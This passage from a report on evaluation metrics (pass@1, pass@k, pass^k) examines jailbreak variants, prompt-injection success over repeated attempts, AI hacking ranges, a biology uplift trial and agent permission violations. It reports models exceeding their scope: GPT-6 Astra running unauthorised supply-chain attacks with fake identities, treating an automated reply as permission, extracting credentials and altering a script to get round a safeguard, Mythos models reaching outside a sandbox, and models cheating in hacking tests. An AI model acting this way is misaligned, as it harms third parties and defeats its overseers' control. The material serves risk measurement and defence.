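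The requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in an earlier study's category on political activities and found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Answers to the allowed requests still raise the attack success rate, even though they don't break the policy.

### Attacks with many variants

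An attack method can often be run with different settings, and each variant may succeed on different requests. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested two families of attack on small open models, using 100 harmful requests. They compared the success rate of the best single variant with what they call union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded.

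The table gives their results for one of the families, which had 36 variants.

| Target model | Average variant | Best variant | At least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The three figures for Mistral-7B are all correct, but they describe different attackers. An attacker who picks one variant at random and uses it once has a 15.9% chance of success on a randomly chosen request. One who already knows the best variant has an 81% chance, and one who can try all 36 will succeed on every request in the set. The other family had far fewer variants. Its best one succeeded on 69% of requests to the same model, and using three variants raised this to 88%.

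Maple and colleagues argue that defenders need the union figure, since blocking only the best variant could leave many requests exposed. They also propose measuring how unusual the best variant is by taking the difference between its success rate and the average, then dividing that difference by its success rate. For the 36 variants on Mistral-7B, the result is 0.80, so the average variant succeeded a fifth as often as the best.

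Union coverage resembles pass@k, except that the attempts differ by design. With one answer from each of 36 variants, it reflects both the variety of the attempts and their number. Repeating the best variant 36 times would show how much of the increase came from variety. The results so far show that one variant's success rate can seriously understate what an attacker who tries several could achieve, at least on these small models.

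### Prompt injection after one attempt and after many

Developers have begun to publish results showing the effect of repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a task. For example, a user may ask the agent to summarize an email that contains an instruction to send private files elsewhere.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 28 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. A successful attack makes the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking data or making a payment. The test uses 1,130 attacks, selected because they tended to work on more than one model. The values in the last column of the table are calculated.

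| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | 15 attempts, calculated from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Allowing 15 attempts multiplied the attacker's chance of success by between six and eleven. This was less than the average single-attempt success rate would suggest, as one would expect if some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. By the identity above, the probability of withstanding all 15 attempts was 98.0% for Opus 5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 83.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from a developer other than Anthropic.

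Anthropic also observes that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Unlike in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the unequal numbers of attempts strengthen the conclusion, because the model that did better faced more attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include additional safeguards. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the figures cover a fixed list of attacks.

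Anthropic used an automated tool from Gray Swan to test against an attacker who adapts. The tool had already trained on 40 coding scenarios with earlier models, and it had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic also ran it on 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. The table shows why the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success need separate columns.

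| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding, with an extra safeguard | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Opus 5 had almost the same success rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but its coding successes were spread over a third of the scenarios, while its computer-use successes were all in one. A developer might fix the computer-use problem by studying that scenario, but would have to look much more widely to fix the coding problem.

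With Mythos 5, the extra safeguard slightly reduced the share of attempts that succeeded, but the attacker got through in three more scenarios. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, a developer would conclude that the safeguard helped slightly if they looked only at attempts, or that it made things worse if they looked only at scenarios.

Anthropic describes this test as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker may not need to repeat the attack, because, as Anthropic notes, one instruction on a public web page can affect every agent that reads the page. In that case, *k* may be the number of visits. If each visit had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the attacker would have an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 visits.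 Visits to the same page are unlikely to be independent, though, and an instruction that the model always ignores will fail however many agents read it.

Older results show that attack success depends heavily on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, even after 200 attempts. In a computer-use test of the same model, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With additional safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. On a different benchmark, attacks on its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Because the tests differ, we can't use these figures to measure exactly how much newer models have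 improved.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt-injection tests. It also warns that the newer model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) welcomes the progress in specific cases but says that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. If so, each attempt will still have some chance of success, and how much that matters will depend on how many attempts attackers get.

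Few developers publish enough data to calculate that effect. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Google and Meta had published no results by number of attempts for the models compared.

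## Threats in which attempts are few or every attempt must succeed

The attackers in the previous section could fail many times and still do harm. Other threats leave less room for failure. A spy may lose access to a network after one mistake, so the metric that fits is pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt. A plan with ten different steps may need all of them to work, so its chance of success depends on ten different success rates. An AI agent that handles a company's payments has to stay within its permissions every day, and it is the only one of the three that pass^k fits.

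### When a failure can end the operation

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure ends the operation with probability *d*, perhaps because defenders notice the intruder and close the way in. After any other failure, the attacker is back where they started. The chance of eventual success, *S*, is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, surviving and succeeding later:

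*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

Solving for *S* gives:

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table shows calculated values for an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or a failure ends the operation.

| Success rate per attempt | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.01 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 71% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
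| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When *d* is 0, the attacker can retry forever, and the result is pass@k for a very large *k*. When *d* is 1, the attacker has a single chance, and the result is pass@1. For values in between, a larger budget soon stops helping. With a 2% success rate and a *d* of 0.1, the operation lasts 8.5 attempts on average, so an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts is hardly more likely to succeed than one who can afford 50. The expected cost per success is misleading here because it assumes the attacker can keep paying to try again.

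An attacker with a low success rate *p* has about an even chance of succeeding before being detected when *d*, the chance that a failure is detected, equals *p*. At a success rate of 2%, that means about one failure in 50 gives the attacker away. A benchmark for this threat therefore needs to measure how often a model's failures would be detected, as well as how often it succeeds.

Improvements in a model's success rate also matter most to attackers with few chances. Raising the rate from 2% to 20% saves money for an attacker who can retry forever, but doesn't change whether they eventually succeed. For an attacker with few chances, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 17% to 71% when *d* is 0.1, and from 2% to 20% when *d* is 1.

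If an attacker has one chance and the model's success rate on the target is 80%, the attack has an 80% chance of succeeding. Pass^k may seem like the right metric because it measures consistency, but the model's pass^8 of 17% is the chance of eight successes in a row, and the attacker needs only one.

Consistency can still help an attacker choose a target. Two models might each succeed in 50% of break-in attempts on average. One has a 50% chance against every system, while the other always succeeds against half of the systems and never against the rest. Rehearsing on private copies of the systems doesn't help an attacker who uses the first model, but an attacker who uses the second can find a system it always breaks into and use their single attempt there.

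Irregular says an analyst of such operations would need to know how sensitive the target is, how much exposure the attacker can tolerate, what part humans play, and how many attempts the attacker can realistically make before detection. It suggests that a very high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

The formula assumes that *p* and *d* stay the same. In practice, each failure may make defenders more alert or teach the attacker something useful. The success rate also varies between targets, so a tester should apply the formula to each target and then average the results. For example, if half of all targets have a success rate of 4% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average rate is 2%. With a *d* of 0.01, the chance of success against a randomly chosen target is 40%, but applying the formula to the average rate gives 67%.

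### A test without defenders

Tests of AI hacking often measure *p* in conditions where nobody can end the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no planted route for an attacker. Models had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for the two Astra models as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, respectively.

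A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so 78% is a reasonable lower bound for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate. An attacker with only one chance would probably succeed under the same conditions.

Those conditions favoured the attacker, however. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a fault in the network let them start further inside than AISI intended. The network's computers ran automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

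A security team would also have had plenty of time to respond. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a team had a 5% chance of stopping the attack in each hour. A run of median length would then finish 45% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. Both models scored perfectly in the test, but the faster one would be about four times as likely to succeed against this team.

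### Chains of different steps

Some attacks work only if several different steps all succeed. If ten steps each succeed 80% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. But an attacker who notices when a step has failed, and can try each step up to three times, completes each step 99.2% of the time and has a 92% chance of completing all ten.

An attacker who discovers a failure only at the end has to repeat the whole chain, and three tries give a 29% chance of success. A way to check each step therefore helps the attacker far more than a way to check the final result.

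Failures during a chain can also end the operation. If each failed attempt at a step has a 10% chance of doing so, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the formula above gives a 97.6% chance of getting through each step, and therefore a 78% chance of completing all ten. Without that risk, an attacker who kept trying would be certain to succeed.

Multiplying ten success rates of 80% gives the same number as pass^10 for a task with an 80% success rate. But when the steps differ in difficulty, raising their average success rate to the tenth power overstates the chance of completing the chain. Suppose nine steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The average is 90.1%, which gives 35% when raised to the tenth power, but the chance of completing all ten steps is 9%.

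The error goes the other way on benchmarks, where differences in difficulty between tasks make pass^k higher than the average success rate implies. This is because failing one step stops the whole chain, while failing one task lowers only that task's share of the benchmark score. Measuring pass^k on a set of separate steps therefore doesn't measure the chance of completing them in sequence.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

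The steps in a real chain are rarely independent, because someone who does well at one may also do well at the next. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this from a randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with their safety filters off.

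The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, as did five of the 76 without. The table compares these results with success on the separate tasks. The DNA and virus figures are derived from the published differences and ratios between the groups, and the last row is calculated.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
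|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All three, if the tasks were independent | 1.2% | 2.0% |

In both groups, more people completed the whole sequence than expected from the success rates on the separate tasks. This is partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. Accounting for this raises the expected completion rates to only 2.2% and 2.8%. The rest of the gap may come from chance, differences in skill, and dropouts, who could not complete any later task.

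When Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial, they assumed a moderate correlation between growing cells and producing a virus. With that correlation, they expected success rates for the whole sequence of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. If the tasks were independent, their assumed success rates for each task would have given 13.0% and 31.2%. The tasks proved much harder than expected.

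#### Progress without completion

Results on the separate tasks suggest that AI models gave some help. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. For example, 75.3% of the AI group grew cells successfully through at least one round, compared with 64.5% of the internet group. In a statistical model of how far people progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

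Completion is the relevant outcome for a threat that requires the whole chain, but nine successes are too few to tell whether AI helped. One more success in the AI group would have made the two completion rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI reducing the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

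Measuring progress on each step helps to show where people fail. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed anyway. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, a step at which most people in both groups failed. Better help with the easier step can do little to help people complete the whole process while most still fail at the harder one.

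#### Slow attempts

Participants could try each task as many times as they liked, but they had only 39 four-hour sessions. The cell-growing task required them to keep cells healthy through three rounds in a row, so a late failure could set them back days. Half of the AI group had succeeded after 31 days, and half of the internet group after 45 days. The median number of attempts at assembling DNA and at producing a virus was two in both groups.

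A threat model for laboratory work needs a small *k* even if nobody limits the number of attempts, because cells take days to grow. Someone with more equipment could run several attempts at once, but each would still take days. An attacker working on a copy of a program can make hundreds of attempts in the same time.

The trial also made failures easier to notice. Participants could send DNA samples for analysis every day and get the results within 24 hours. Without a check like that, someone might discover a mistake only after a later step failed, and would then have to work out which step caused it.

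The completion rate of 5.2% is the share of people who succeeded within eight weeks, including retries, so it is not a success rate per attempt. If 20 such people worked independently, the chance that at least one completed all three tasks would be about 66%. The figure for people without AI models is 74%, and the gap again comes from a difference of one success.

Even completing all three tasks was easier than carrying out a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and gave participants ready-made DNA for the virus task. Poor work in one task therefore didn't spoil the next, although it could in a real project. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is better evidence of how separate tasks relate to a complete sequence than of what current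 models can help a novice achieve.

### Behaving properly on every occasion

A deployed agent has to stay within its permissions every time it runs. The chance that it does so on all *k* runs is its pass^k, and the chance of at least one violation is 1 − pass^k. This risk grows with use even if the agent never changes. The same calculation applies to an AI that had to act undetected over a long period, because it would have to avoid detection every time it acted.

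In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

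AISI tested Astra before its public release on a security task with a limited scope, and the model attacked simulated targets outside that scope. The OpenAI filters that normally block such activity were switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the test environment had no internet access and that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra created fake identities, submitted harmless contributions to a software project, and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts until a reviewer accepted its malicious code.

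Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

The table shows how quickly these rates would accumulate over repeated runs of the same test. The figures are arithmetic and assume independent runs.

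| Number of runs | Chance of no completed attack, GPT-6 Astra | Chance of no completed attack, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 18% | 72% |
| 10 | 3% | 52% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 4% |

Although 6.3% is much lower than 29.2%, at that rate Sol would still have almost an even chance of completing at least one attack in ten runs. GPT-5.5's score of zero also doesn't show that it would never complete an attack. AISI may have run each model 48 times, since 29.2% and 6.3% match 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If so, GPT-5.5 could have a true rate as high as 6% and still have a 5% chance of scoring zero.

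We cannot predict from the table how often either model would attack anyone in ordinary use, because AISI drew on earlier incidents to design a situation likely to bring out this behaviour, and most users will never create one like it. The most important limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model that suspects a test might be more careful, or less careful because it believes nobody can get hurt.

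Unauthorised attacks have occurred outside simulations. In an earlier exercise comprising 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. A later AISI post describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during that incident. This makes it harder to dismiss the results for Astra as a product of the simulation, though it doesn't establish how often Astra would carry out such attacks outside one.

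### Different rates in different settings

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in these tests, over 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious violations and Sol 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read private messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard.

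If each flag came from a different task, Astra was flagged in about one in 1,600 tasks and Sol in about one in 740. Over 1,000 independent tasks, Astra would have a 47% chance of at least one serious violation and Sol a 74% chance. Astra did better, but a business that gave it thousands of tasks should still expect some violations.

Both rankings can be correct because the tests cover different situations. Suppose OpenAI's rates apply to most of a business's tasks, but a few tasks resemble AISI's test. If all violations count equally, Astra would commit fewer than Sol only when fewer than about three in every 1,000 tasks were like AISI's. This is only an illustration, since a completed supply-chain attack may do much more damage than a flagged violation, and AISI had switched off safeguards that users would normally have. Still, an agent's record over many tasks can depend heavily on how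 it handles a rare type of task.

A benchmark's pass^k describes only an agent that repeats one task. If the agent will do varied work, the tester should instead raise its average rate of proper behaviour to the power of *k*, provided the test tasks reflect that work.

The result also depends on what counts as a violation. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests, meaning that the model tried to take a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). At that rate, it would have a 26% chance of completing ten tests without trying to cheat. AISI's category is broader than completed supply-chain attacks and includes failed attempts. A developer who wants an agent that never tries to exceed its permissions needs to count these attempts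 as well.

A clean record in testing is limited evidence of good behaviour over a long deployment, for the same reason that repeated failures were limited evidence that a persistent attacker would fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even in a single setting, a tester would need about 58 clean trials for every task in the deployment, the same ratio as for the attacker.

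Monitoring can lower the risk without changing the model. If a monitor stopped nine out of ten of Astra's serious violations and missed the rest at random, the chance of an unstopped violation in 1,000 everyday tasks would fall from 47% to 6%. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance would be 47% again. AISI says that sandboxing (confining an agent to an isolated environment) and monitoring may both be necessary to prevent harm, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

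Detection can also reduce *k*. If the developer withdraws or repairs an agent after its first detected violation, *k* is the number of occasions the agent has before somebody notices. An agent whose violations go unnoticed for a month has far more chances to do harm than one whose first violation triggers an alarm.

### Matching metrics to scenarios

The table covers threats that need only one success, as well as those that allow few attempts or require every attempt to succeed. A real operation may fit several rows, for example when an attacker prepares in private and then has a single attempt at a live target.

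| Scenario | Metric | What the tester also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker retries freely on a private copy and can recognise success | Pass@k, with expected cost per success | The attacker's budget and the cost of each attempt |
| An attacker makes one attempt at each of many targets and will accept any success | 1 − (1 − average success rate)^*k* | The number of targets, *k*, and whether they resemble the test tasks |
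| A user repeats a prohibited request until the model answers | Attacker's pass@k, which equals 1 − safeguard's pass^k | How many attempts the provider allows, and whether the answers are useful |
| An attacker cannot tell which attempt worked | Pass@1, or more with a partial checker | How well the attacker can choose between answers |
| An attacker has one chance at a live target | Pass@1 on tasks like the target | Whether the attacker can rehearse or choose the target |
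| A target allows a fixed, small number of tries | Pass@k with that number as *k* | Whether failures alert the defenders before the limit |
| Each failure may end the operation | *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*) for each target, then averaged | How often a failure ends the operation, *d* |
| A chain of different steps must all work | Success rate for the whole chain, measured from start to finish | Which steps the attacker can check and retry |
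| An agent must behave properly every time it repeats one task | Pass^k | The number of occasions before someone would notice a violation |
| An agent must behave properly over varied tasks | (Average rate of proper behaviour)^*k* | How common the riskiest tasks are in real use |
| An AI must act undetected over a long period | Pass^k for avoiding detection | How often it would face a check, and whether the checks are independent |

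## How a mismatched metric misstates danger

Published tests of dangerous capabilities use several of the metrics in that table, sometimes for the same model. A reader who treats their scores as directly comparable, or applies a score to the wrong kind of attacker, can overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### What developers and testers publish

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested a model, when they release it, and outside testers also publish results. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* summarises OpenAI's own figures for that model, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an outside tester's figures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers a recent Anthropic release, and hugobowne's *Section 3* contains notes on the system card for the older Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's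 *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports results from AISI.

| Model | Test | Published result | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 88.0% on the first attempt, 99.2% within four | Pass@1 and pass@4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular's CyScenarioBench | 59% average success rate | Pass@1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular's Atomic suite | 20 of 22 challenges solved at least once | Pass@k |
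| Claude Mythos 5.2 | CVE Rediscovery (1,829 known software flaws) | 89.6% rediscovered | Share of flaws found |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 100% on 35 puzzles | Pass@1 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's expert-level hacking tasks | 71.4% average pass rate | Pass@1 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's 32-step network | 2 of 10 attempts | Count of successes and trials |

Irregular's two results for Astra are on different scales. The 59% average is a success rate per attempt, while the "at least once" result depends on how many attempts the model had. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every challenge would solve about 27% of the challenges at least once if given three attempts at each, and about 96% if given thirty.

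An average also doesn't determine pass@k or pass^k, because it doesn't show how success rates vary between tasks. If trials of each task are independent, Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench is compatible with a pass@5 from 59% to 98.8% and a pass^5 from 7.1% to 59%.

The SRE-Bench results narrow the range because they include a second value of *k*. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to noze. From the first-attempt rate alone, pass@4 could have been as high as 96.2%, so many of Sol's failures must have been on tasks it almost never solved. Astra's consistency is still uncertain, because its pass^4 could be anywhere from 54% to 84% if OpenAI averaged the first-attempt figure over the same four attempts.

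Some disclosures give a verdict instead of a score. Google defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Such a verdict doesn't show whether a model never completes an attack or completes it too rarely to count. Some companies have disclosed even less. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rated Meta's account of its cyber tests for Llama 4 as minimal, with no quantitative results.

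Industry guidance already asks for most of the information needed to choose a metric. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that threat models state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and the type of attacker, from novices to the most capable groups. A developer could add how many attempts such an attacker gets and what happens after a failure, then report the metric that fits. A realistic target isn't enough to determine either of these. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute based the defences of its Zero Energy network on a threat model. The same network could still represent a company that notices the first failed intrusion or one that never checks for intrusions.

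### The 32-step network

AISI's earlier simulation, The Last Ones, shows how much the description of a single result can depend on the metric. It models a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. The last two columns of the table contain values calculated with the counting formulas from the earlier sections.

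| Model | Runs completed | Pass@5 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 78% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 92% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 100% | 17% |

A report on the same ten runs could give the April version a 92% chance of taking over the network within five tries, or a less than 1% chance of doing so three times in a row. The first figure is relevant to an attacker whose failures go unnoticed. The test resembled that situation because, as The Decoder notes, the network had no active defences. The second figure has little to do with this threat, because an attacker needs to take over the network only once.

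All these figures are very uncertain. Three successes in ten runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Over that range, pass@5 runs from 29% to 99.5% and pass^3 from 0.03% to 28%. The later version's pass@5 of 100% means only that it had fewer than five failures. If its true success rate were 60%, all five attempts would still fail about 1% of the time.

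Even the improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes would split at least that unevenly in 37% of such comparisons. Luck could also explain why GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview rank differently on AISI's two tests. GPT-5.5 completed one fewer run on the network but scored higher on the expert-level tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%. monkfrom.earth gives margins of error of 8.0 and 8.7 percentage points for those scores, so neither test establishes which model is better.

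### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes time horizons, which people can easily mistake for a measure of consistency. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it falls to 80%.

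The 80% horizon requires a higher success rate on a single attempt than the 50% horizon, but it doesn't measure pass^8, which is only 17% for a task with an 80% success rate. The curve also pools tasks of similar length, so it doesn't show whether a model at its 50% horizon succeeds half the time on each task or always succeeds on half the tasks and fails on the rest.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The curve METR uses has a fixed shape, so these two points determine the rest of it. In this example, the odds of success fall by a factor of four each time the task gets eight times longer.

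| Success rate on one attempt | Task length for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 99% | 15 seconds |
| 80% | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 10% | 108 hours |

A user who needs 99% reliability can trust the model with very little. But an attacker who can recognise success and try seven times has a 52% chance of completing a task that takes a person 108 hours, provided the 10% success rate applies to every task of that length. The top and bottom rows also depend on the curve holding at task lengths far from most of the data, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

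### Low averages where retries are cheap

The April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its runs. At that rate, an attacker who can start again unnoticed needs an average of only 3.3 runs to succeed. A developer might reasonably decide that a model which fails most of its runs is too unreliable to be dangerous, and so underestimate the risk.

Those runs may cost little. On the harder Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168, as Mathur reports, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the cost of the fastest at about $50. If each run on the 32-step network also cost $168, a model with a 30% success rate would cost an expected $560 per success. Most criminals could then afford to use the "unreliable" model, at least against a network that nobody was watching.

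The same mistake can make an agent's behaviour look safer than it is. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The violation rate per scenario fell nearly sevenfold from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 20 scenarios like these fell much less, from 99% to 47%. Over 100 scenarios, it would still be 96% for the newer model. Most of Anthropic's scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so an agent doing ordinary work should break out much less often.

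### High scores for attackers with one chance

A high pass@k can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Irregular found that Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once, a score of 91%. If Astra had solved each of those 20 in only one attempt out of ten, its average success rate would be 9%, which would be the relevant figure for an intruder with a single chance at a randomly chosen target. The actual average may be much higher, and Irregular's other test suggests that Astra often succeeds on a single attempt.

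Biology tests have a similar problem when experts grade the answers. Suppose a model writes a correct laboratory plan 15% of the time. An expert who reads ten drafts has an 80% chance of finding at least one correct plan. A novice who cannot tell the drafts apart has only a 15% chance of picking a correct one, and may spend weeks on a plan before discovering that it doesn't work. Using the 80% figure in a threat model for novices would greatly exaggerate the danger, and using 15% for experts would understate it.

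A low best score is more reassuring than a low average. In an exercise that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.2, teams used the model to write plans, and graders scored the results. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic as saying that no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the average had been 3 but a few reports had scored 9, a capable team might have found a good plan by trying again. A small exercise could still miss a rare success.

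Overstating danger is also harmful, because developers usually add safeguards when they judge a model more dangerous, and these also block legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the wider safety margin it chose for Claude Fable 5.1 would block some benign requests. With Fable 5.2, it reported about 55% fewer blocks in early testing and described the safeguards as equally robust. Overstating danger can prevent security staff, biologists and others who do sensitive but legitimate work from using a model at all.

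### Rankings that reverse

Models A and B in the table are hypothetical, and the figures are calculated. Model A has a 50% chance of success on every task. Model B always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| What the user or attacker needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 60% |
| At least one success in two attempts | 75% | 60% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | 99.6% | 60% |
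| Success on all eight attempts | 0.4% | 60% |

B scores higher on pass@1, but A overtakes it if the attacker gets a second attempt. Detection can put B ahead again. If each failure ends the operation with probability *d* and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, A's chance of eventual success is 1/(1 + *d*). B's stays at 60%, because further attempts never help it. A is therefore more dangerous unless a failure ends the operation more than two-thirds of the time.

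Real models also change rank with the metric. Among the five models from Li and colleagues' business tests in the earlier table, Claude Opus 5 fell from first on pass@1 to fourth on pass@20, while Qwen3.8-27B rose from last to third. Those were office tasks with a simulated customer, so they don't show that the same reversal would happen in tests of hacking or biology.

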